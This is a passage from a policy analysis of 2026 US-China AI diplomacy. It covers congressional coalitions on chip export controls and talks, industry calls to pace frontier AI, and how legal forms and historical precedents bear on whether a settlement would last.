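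Other specialists hold similar views. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) wants talks confined to extreme risks and rejects both a trade of "chips for safety" and a broad détente. He is more hopeful than McGuire about Chinese intentions, partly because a Shanghai laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks and an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think neither country is ready to slow down but that they have plenty to discuss.

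So these people agree on holding small, separate talks and on not offering chips in exchange. They have no votes in Congress themselves, but many members who do also oppose selling the chips. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren announced that she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill against certain chip sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). David Feith (2026), a former Trump official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power would probably decide the competition and that export controls were helping to widen the American advantage in it.

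The other half of managed competition, dialogue with China, has mostly received polite statements of support. In May, ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said it was important to maintain dialogue with China, but the same statement attacked Trump for failing to counter China at the summit. Among Republican legislators, James Lankford's openness to AI talks is about the only evidence of support. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that hawks can accept a technical dialogue, but their example is McGuire, who doesn't have to face a primary.

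### Sanders and the populist right

Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator, wants more from Beijing than any of the specialists do. In April 2026 he invited American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol to discuss AI's dangers. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen criticised him for including Chinese scientists, and that Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists could sit down together. Bessent was leading AI talks with China within five months.

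Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, one of the Chinese guests, called the AI race between the US and China an "inaccurate narrative", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*. Sanders has moved some way towards that view, and Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) describes him as breaking with Washington's usual position.

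Sen. Bernie Sanders' demands have grown since. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office released in May, welcomed the talks and proposed that scientists from both countries draw up "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. He also wanted progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, by which he means AI that is smarter than any human and able to act beyond human control. He cited the arms control that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev as a precedent.

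In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists export controls among the means. Sanders may therefore still vote with China hawks to restrict chip exports, even though he rejects the AI race.

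Sanders and Casar named no Republican sponsor. Their best hope of finding one is among populist conservatives, who distrust large technology companies about as much as Sanders does. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a halt to developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, sponsored a bill that year with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to require developers to submit advanced AI systems for federal testing.

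This alliance would run into trouble over China. In January 2025 Hawley introduced a bill that would ban AI trade and much joint AI research with China. Depending on how officials interpret it, the bill could outlaw some of the scientific exchange that Sanders wants. Blumenthal was wary of AI talks with China in May.

The left and the populist right were both on the winning side when the Senate struck down the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1. But that vote left existing law unchanged, and senators could support it for different reasons. A treaty would require 67 of them to agree to the same terms. Republican voters may be more open to a treaty than Republican politicians are, since many told pollsters in May that they would support an AI agreement with China negotiated by Trump.

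### Researchers and company leaders who want to slow down

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination and did not call for a slowdown now. Their request mentions neither China nor chips, which surely made it easier to sign.

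The AI labs want governments involved because they face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each like three more months to test their models. If only one takes the time, it loses customers to the other, so both release early. A rule that binds both would give each the extra testing time.

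Countries may face the same problem. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But Amodei said in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would make sense for both to keep advancing AI because it has so much economic and military value. Both arguments could be right, since two rivals may be better off if both hold back, yet each may still race if it can't tell what the other is doing. Despite his worries about AI, Amodei therefore rejects parity and wants the United States to keep a lead large enough that it can give up some of it to work on safety.

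In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as they could verify compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the domestic half of this plan into principles for a law. The law would require risk assessments, tests and audits, put evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. The government could block dangerous training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next.

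Amodei wants international coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He applauds the incident channel that Trump agreed with Xi. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that he also asked Congress for the three chip bills in the defence package. That puts him close to McGuire's position. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes that remark as a reason to keep him away from diplomacy.

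Amodei's plan needs the chip controls because waiting uses up the lead. If the United States is six to nine months ahead, as Sacks estimates, and Chinese developers do not slow down, a 90-day wait could use up between a third and a half of that lead, and a second wait for the next model would use up as much again. The actual loss would be smaller, since companies could do other useful work in the meantime. But Amodei would still need either a growing lead or Chinese cooperation to keep the limit in place for long.

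Other company leaders have moved in the same direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on 30 November on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law, and the companies had only a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

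Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's largest firms shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him as reasoning that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a giant company can absorb but the makers of many small, customised models cannot. In September he had argued more simply that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission. Bolt (2026) applauded that argument in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

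The signatories' answer to the simpler objection is that slowing down alone means losing to whoever doesn't. Companies can still do a little by themselves, as Anthropic did when it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Lawmakers could exempt small developers to avoid the costs that Sacks describes, but that would leave in place the danger that safety advocates see in small models anyone can download and alter.

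People who would otherwise never side with Sacks share his suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Amodei proposed slowing the AI race while his own company was winning it and preparing to go public. Writing in the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House officials describe AI leaders as a political liability.

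This group therefore has some of the most prominent voices in the debate and money for campaigns, but hardly any votes of its own. Chip controls are the exception. They are Amodei's most successful request in Congress, which already favored them. Warren announced her bill with Banks just after meeting Amodei, though both senators had wanted tighter controls long before then.

### The restraint think tanks

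The Quincy Institute, the best-known think tank devoted to restraint, began in 2019 with money from the foundations of George Soros, a liberal, and Charles Koch, a libertarian. That pairing reflects a strategy of uniting an anti-war left with conservatives who want fewer commitments abroad. The institute has been cautious on AI. Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, covered Sanders's panel in April and ended with the speakers' hope that Trump and Xi would make progress on AI safety. The article suggests that the editors are sympathetic to Sanders's approach, but it does not set out a policy for the institute.

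The strategy may work less well for technology than for troops. A progressive and a libertarian can both vote to bring soldiers home without agreeing about what to do next, but on AI the progressive wants a powerful regulator while the libertarian wants the government to leave companies alone. Lonergan and Jensen, who apply restraint to AI most fully, would pair gentler economic pressure on China with lighter regulation of technology firms, a combination Sanders could not support.

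### Where each group stands

| Group | Talks | Shared guardrails | Rough parity | Looser chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Bessent | Support: MacCarthy and Schonander | Support a minimum: Trump's NBC interview | Oppose: Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen | Support for the H200: MeriTalk |
| Nvidia | Supports: Huang's September gala speech | No known position | Opposes: Huang's Senate testimony | Supports: its lobbying in September, as Mills reports |
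| McGuire | Supports, on safety only: McGuire | Supports later, from a stronger position: McGuire | Opposes: McGuire | Opposes: McGuire |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Support: MacCarthy and Schonander | Perhaps after trust has grown: MacCarthy and Schonander | No known position | No known position, but oppose trading chips for safety: MacCarthy and Schonander |
| Sanders | Supports: Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders | Supports a treaty: Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders | No known position | Leans against: Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders |
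| Hawley, for the populist right | No known position | No known position | Opposes: his January 2025 bill | Opposes: his January 2025 bill |
| Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" | Support an international effort: Willison | Support preparing the tools: Mowshowitz | No known position | No known position |
| Amodei | Supports: Amodei | Supports, if verifiable: Amodei | Opposes: ChinaTalk | Opposes: Amodei |
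| Restraint writers | Favourable coverage: Responsible Statecraft | No known position | Accept: Lonergan and Jensen | Lean in favour: Lonergan and Jensen |

### Could talks with tight controls win the most support?

Talks alone appear at first to have the broadest support in the table. Nearly everyone listed supports some form of talks, and adding tight controls drives away Nvidia and its allies. Adding demands to a proposal can't increase the number of people who agree with all of it.

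It can still have more votes, because a legislator who suspects that talks will turn into concessions may accept them if the controls are already law. Hawkish senators accepted arms control treaties in much the same way, after presidents had promised more military spending. Warren, Banks, McGuire and Amodei all want tight controls, and they form the broadest combination in the table, covering both parties, two administrations and one of the leading AI companies.

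By December 2026 Washington had more or less arrived at managed competition, with an AI dialogue under way, tighter rules on remote access and three chip bills in the defence package, although H200 sales remained legal. Nobody had planned this as a whole. Bessent ran the talks, and members of Congress who barely mentioned them wrote the bills. The policy's support is therefore more an overlap between groups than a coalition, which would matter if Beijing made the talks conditional on access to chips. Congress would probably keep the controls and let the talks end, while Trump might well prefer to trade. Very few members of Congress have shown that they care about both the talks and the controls, and neither chamber has voted on them together.

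The hypothesis also gets weaker as the talks get more ambitious. Technical exchanges face little opposition because they put no burden on American companies. A guardrail that slowed those companies would lose the support of Sacks and probably Trump, who opposes strong regulation at home. The specialists might split too, since MacCarthy and Schonander oppose red lines or limits on releases until trust has grown. Parity would not fit into the package either, because the package's most committed backers want controls in order to prevent parity. Anthropic states as a principle that democracies must lead in AI. The version of managed competition that accommodates China least can therefore win the broadest support.

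### Would Beijing talk under pressure?

Advocates of restraint object that China may refuse. Lonergan and Jensen warn that coercion can provoke retaliation, and Beijing has retaliated before by halting dialogue. It cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Both disputes concerned Taiwan, the issue on which China is most sensitive, so it may react less strongly to chip controls.

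A related objection is that Beijing might attend the talks but refuse any deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement on pacing AI that leaves it permanently in second place. If so, McGuire's plan could defeat itself, because a freeze would be less attractive to Beijing if China were two years behind than if it were eight months behind. Critics of the controls also doubt the belief behind them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* links the controls to the idea that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks, wins the whole contest. Someone who rejects that idea will see less reason to risk the talks for a longer lead.

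Hawks reply that Beijing negotiates because of pressure. Chinese officials went to Geneva in 2024 after two rounds of chip controls, and Xi discussed guardrails with Trump in Shenzhen on the day new restrictions took effect. McGuire adds that if China expects to catch up, it has no reason to accept limits that would stop it from doing so. American models may already worry people in Beijing. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws, a Chinese think tank asked for access and Amodei refused.

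McGuire also writes that Cold War nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments into two agreements within nine months. He uses this history to explain why Chinese leaders, who never went through such a crisis, are harder to persuade. The history also bears on his own remedy. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, and Moscow signed the agreements, but it also spent the following decade building missiles until it had roughly caught up.

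The evidence so far supports the hawks' view that chip controls do not keep China away from AI talks, though nobody has tried controls as tight as McGuire wants. It is much less clear whether pressure can win a binding limit, partly because McGuire would leave Beijing no way to earn relief from it. Under his approach, China could bargain for limits on American models but not for chips, which are what its diplomats asked about in Geneva. Salib and Goldstein would instead threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that bound both countries. Beijing would at least know how to avoid the penalty, but hawks who want the controls for their own sake would have to be willing to give some of them up.

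## What would make a settlement outlast one president, and what would undo it

Beijing would judge an American promise on AI partly by how long it expected the promise to last. Trump leaves office in January 2029, and the White House changed party in five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. A settlement would therefore have to survive a successor who might well have campaigned against it.

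### Four legal forms

The easiest form of settlement is an informal understanding, in which two leaders state what they intend to do. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi each said his government would not hack companies for commercial gain. By November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was publicly accusing China of breaking that promise. Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen about humans in military decisions is also an informal understanding.

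An executive agreement can bind the United States under international law without a Senate vote, provided the president already has legal authority for what he promises. But a 1961 arms control law bars him from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or under a new law passed by Congress. That rule might cover a deal on autonomous weapons but probably not one on testing commercial models. The president would still need a domestic law to make companies run those tests.

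A statute is harder to pass and to undo than an agreement a president makes alone. In 1972 Congress passed one to approve Nixon's interim limits on offensive nuclear missiles, which he had not submitted as a treaty. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and a later president can still leave it, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from Nixon's missile defence treaty after giving the required six months' notice. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. It could try the same with an AI treaty, though no court has ruled on the NATO law.

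| Form | Votes needed | How a successor could end it | Value to Beijing as a promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding | None | By ignoring it | Low, unless both sides would act that way anyway |
| Executive agreement | None, if the president already has the legal authority | By giving notice | Moderate, but low if the other party has denounced it |
| Statute | A majority in the House, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature | Only with a new law, though he could enforce it weakly | High, for whatever the law itself does |
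| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | By giving notice, unless Congress has forbidden it | Highest, though less than before 2002 |

The new Senate makes the stronger forms of settlement, a statute or a treaty, slightly easier to achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2026 Election by the Numbers* had Democrats on course for 56 seats. If all of them supported an AI agreement, a statute would need four Republican votes and a treaty eleven.

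Legal form alone does not determine whether an agreement lasts, however. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 as an executive agreement, and presidents of both parties renewed it for more than four decades. When it came up for renewal in 2023, House Republicans urged the Biden administration to let it lapse. The two governments extended it briefly, then renewed it for five years in December 2024 after limiting it to basic research and excluding critical and emerging technologies, including AI. The agreement lasted because it required little of Washington and because negotiators removed the part that had become contentious.

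### How earlier agreements failed

Congress can undo an agreement by attaching a condition to the law needed to carry it out. In October 1972 the Nixon administration signed a trade agreement that promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs, while Moscow promised to repay $722 million of wartime debt. The tariff change required legislation. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik amended the bill that became the Trade Act of 1974 to deny normal tariffs and government credits to countries with state-run economies that restricted emigration. The Senate adopted Jackson's amendment by 88 votes to 0. Gerald Ford signed the act on 3 January 1975, and a week later Moscow refused to put the trade agreement into effect.

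The amendment was probably not the only cause. Another provision capped export credits for Moscow at $300 million, far less than Soviet leaders had hoped to borrow. Jewish emigration, which Jackson wanted to increase, fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. His supporters note that it rose to about 51,000 in 1979 and credit the law with keeping up the pressure. Congress did not lift the condition for Russia until 2012, about two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed.

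A president who asked Congress to lift a Blackwell ban in return for a Chinese guardrail would face the same danger. Any senator could propose a condition about Xinjiang or Taiwan, and few colleagues would want to vote against it.

Congress can also restrict cooperation through the budget. In 2011, Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, wrote a spending rider now known as the Wolf Amendment. It allows NASA to work bilaterally with China only if Congress specifically authorises the work, or if the agency certifies in advance that it carries no risk of giving away technology and involves no Chinese official implicated in human rights abuses. NASA used this exception in 2021 to exchange orbital data with China so that their spacecraft around Mars would not collide.

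The Wolf Amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which works on AI. In May 2011 that office spent about $3,500 on a dialogue with Chinese officials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the office had broken the law. The Justice Department had already advised that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from using the office for diplomacy. Neither side gave way, and Congress cut the office's budget by about a third in the next spending bill. Wolf retired in 2015, but Congress has renewed his rider every year. A similar rider on the AI dialogue might not stop a determined president from holding meetings, but it would make agencies hesitate to send their experts.

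The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 failed because a new president left it. Obama treated it as a political commitment and never sought the Senate's consent. In March that year, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". The Senate then voted 98 to 1, with only Cotton opposed, for a law that let Congress review the deal. A resolution to reject the deal won 58 Senate votes, two short of the 60 needed to overcome a Democratic filibuster.

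The Iran nuclear deal survived Congress even though majorities in both chambers opposed it. Trump campaigned against it and withdrew in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. China took part in the deal, so its diplomats saw firsthand what happened to an American commitment that only one political party supported.

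### What happened to the AI commitments of 2024 and 2025

Biden's AI diplomacy with China had little lasting effect. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before he left office. When they met about AI in September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called it their first dialogue on the subject, despite the earlier talks in Geneva.

The statement on human control of nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 has fared better. There is no public sign that Trump has renounced it. In December 2024 a section of the annual defence act made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. But the statement has never been seriously tested. It includes no inspections and did not require either military to give up anything it was known to want.

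Biden's Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, shows how quickly a president can drop a predecessor's regulation. It let eighteen close partners buy advanced AI chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and other embargoed countries shut out. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. Chipmakers opposed the rule, and many friendly countries under the caps disliked it.

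By contrast, a restriction aimed directly at China outlasted the president who imposed it. In 2023 Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and other sensitive technologies. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reports that the Treasury's rules stayed in place under Trump and that Congress gave them a firm statutory basis in December 2025. Congress also authorised $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, about nine times the annual sum the Treasury had requested in early 2024.

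Pressure on China has therefore tended to become law, while contact with China has depended on whoever is president. If managed competition consists of talks and tight controls, a change of president could easily leave only the controls. That would suit hawks who never wanted the talks, but it would be a bad deal for Beijing, which might reasonably decide to concede little for a dialogue that could end in 2029.

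### The new Congress

Democrats gained nine Senate seats in November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After the Midterms, Trump Still Holds the Reins on Foreign Policy* counts only two successful overrides on foreign policy in forty years. It also predicts that most Republicans will stand with Trump, because those who survived the election hold safe seats and mainly fear a primary challenge.

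The change of committee chairs may matter more for AI than the seat count. Gregory Meeks will lead House Foreign Affairs, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, is in line to chair it. CBS News' *These Massachusetts Democrats are set to chair powerful congressional committees in 2027* reports on the wider rise of her state's delegation. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, those two committees would receive BIS's file on each H200 sale. Meeks and Warren have already demanded licensing records once.

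Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains that most House chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while the chair of Senate Banking generally needs the senior Republican's agreement or a committee vote. Warren should usually win that vote.

Chris Coons of Delaware is due to chair the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which would handle an AI treaty. Adam Smith and Jack Reed will lead the Armed Services committees, so they will have a large say in the next defence bill. If the Blackwell ban becomes law this month, it will lapse in the middle of the 2028 presidential campaign. A Democratic Congress could extend it in the defence bill of December 2027, and few candidates would want to oppose the extension.

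In *What the New Democratic Congress Can (and Can’t) Do on Foreign Policy*, Acton, Baer and colleagues (2026) expect AI diplomacy to stay largely on course, with Congress gaining "a bit more leeway" to tighten chip controls. They also think the midterms have cleared the way for a serious debate about national AI regulation. A law requiring companies to test powerful models would help a president keep a promise to Xi that he can't now enforce. Democrats could pass such a law for domestic reasons, without voting on China.

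### The candidates for 2028

Vice President JD Vance is wary of AI rules, partly because he believes heavy regulation could hand China an advantage. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation, and in September 2026 he said that AI companies' calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). As president, he could continue the dialogue, since meetings don't restrict American companies, but a legally binding guardrail would contradict what he has said for nearly two years.

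The likely Democratic candidates for 2028 moved quickly on AI in 2026. On 23 August, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) described them as avoiding Sanders's proposal. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (The Big Picture and Beeton, 2026), from a newsletter sympathetic to the party, collects the responses. Ro Khanna called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Illinois governor JB Pritzker wanted immediate action from Washington and the industry. California governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI safety bills on 9 September. That Sunday Pete Buttigieg told NBC that "of course" AI threatened humanity, and called for regulation comparable to that of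 nuclear power and aviation.

All these statements concern domestic rules, and none commits a candidate to offer China anything. A Democrat who wants strict rules at home may need to sound tougher on Beijing to get them. Newsom has already taken an easier line of attack. *Gavin Newsom* (McCormick, 2026) reports that on AI he criticised Trump's part in returning Jensen Huang to Nvidia, calling the episode a collapse of trust in government and the technology industry.

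In a Politico poll reported in September (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*), 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters cared especially about keeping the lead. Defending a mutual slowdown would therefore be riskier for a Republican candidate in a primary than for a Democrat.

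### What could break a settlement

Proven Chinese cheating would drive away the AI companies first. Amodei makes his support for limits conditional on verification, and no company would want to hold back a model while a Chinese rival released one. Hawks who had accepted the deal reluctantly would drop their support too. But cheating need not end an agreement. In 1983 American intelligence found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the missile defence treaty. Ronald Reagan accused Moscow openly but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The treaty's supporters could argue that the United States still gained from it overall. People might not tolerate a violation of an AI agreement for six years if they thought a few months of secret training could decide the race.

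Cheating would do less harm to the parallel measures that MacCarthy and Schonander propose, because it would embarrass the measures' supporters but give Washington no reason to stop testing its own models.

Smuggling would do most damage to a settlement that included chip sales. Warren and Banks would take each new case as proof that the government can't control where chips go, and would lose whatever tolerance they had for the deal. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms amid a federal inquiry into rerouted chips. If a settlement consisted of talks and tight controls, smuggling would probably strengthen support for the controls. The damage would then come from Nvidia's lost sales and Beijing's possible objections to the new restrictions.

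A scandal could also undo a settlement. Huang's resignation weakened Republican protection for chip sellers within weeks, but Trump still met Xi in Shenzhen seven days later and talked about guardrails. If investigators found that someone close to a president had profited from the talks themselves, the Democrats who now accept dialogue would have a strong reason to oppose it.

In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might withdraw from the settlement before anyone in Washington did. It broke off other talks because of disputes over the island in 2022 and 2024. In Congress, nearly all the settlement's supporters would abandon it except Sanders and the advocates of restraint, who might argue that talks mattered more than ever. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so the chip sellers would be busy with their own supply and have little time to lobby for the settlement.

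Washington can also break off talks. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing for four months. When an American fighter shot the balloon down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. This suggests that an AI incident channel might go unused in a crisis, when it would be most useful.

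The effect of a serious AI accident would depend on whose system caused it. If a Chinese model shut down an American hospital network, hawks would demand to know why Washington had been exchanging testing methods with Beijing. If an American model caused the shutdown, Sanders and the safety researchers would press for stricter limits, and the deal-making Republicans around Trump would resist them. McGuire's account of the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that an accident could also save a weak agreement if the two governments used the channel promptly and told each other the truth.

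The change of president is the only one of these events with a set date. Under a Democrat, the settlement would lose the support of the Republicans who had gone along with it for Trump's sake. Under Vance, it would be more likely to lose the support of the researchers and company leaders, if he kept the meetings but refused any binding rule.

### Safeguards that have worked before

A binding limit needs verification, because few of its American supporters would stay without it. But verification only reassures people who fear cheating. It did not save the Iran deal, whose opponents mostly objected to the terms. They thought the limits expired too soon and left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

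Regular reports to Congress can help a settlement last or help undo it, depending on what they require. Under the Iran review law, the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued relief from sanctions served American security. Trump disliked signing and refused in October 2017, seven months before he withdrew. Each deadline required him to endorse his predecessor's deal again and gave him another chance to end it. A factual report on meetings held, incidents reported and tests exchanged would inform Congress without requiring the president to endorse the deal. Under a law that took effect in 2023, the State Department must already tell Congress about significant non-binding arrangements with other governments, so even an informal AI understanding is hard to keep from members for long.

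The safeguard with the best evidence behind it is involving sceptical legislators early. In 1985 the Senate's leaders set up an Arms Control Observer Group, whose members from both parties travelled to Geneva, heard from the negotiators and met Soviet officials. The Senate approved the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and the first START treaty by 93 to 6 in 1992. Republican presidents had negotiated both, which surely helped. Early involvement doesn't guarantee support, since Jon Kyl helped lead the group's successor under Obama and still voted against New START.

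Hawks can also sponsor cooperation. In November 1991 Sam Nunn, the Democrat who had made Carter agree to more defence spending in return for support on SALT II, joined the Republican Richard Lugar to propose using $400 million of the Pentagon's budget to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The Senate agreed by 86 votes to 8. The programme ran in Russia for more than twenty years, under the president who signed it and three successors, and ended mainly because Moscow no longer wanted it. Congress had written it into law and funded it every year, so no new president had to decide whether to start again. The comparison with China is imperfect, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and few in Washington feared that the money would help it catch up.

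A law to fund joint work on AI testing would need to address that fear. Singer proposes limits that might help. Officials could compare how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but would not share the prompts that draw out sensitive information or specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He would also have them work closely with American developers, who know what a conversation might reveal. But the Treasury wants the talks to grow. Bessent said in November that advances in the technology would increase "the need to engage in new areas of risk management", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each new area would need its own limits, whereas the science agreement of 1979 survived by dropping subjects.

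Finding an AI counterpart to Nunn or Lugar may be the hardest part. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that many of the Republicans with the most foreign policy experience are leaving Congress this winter through retirement or defeat. Cotton's hawkish record would reassure doubtful colleagues, but he wants total victory over China and was the only senator to vote against even reviewing the Iran deal. Jim Banks, who has worked with Warren on chips, would be more plausible, but he has given no sign of wanting the job.
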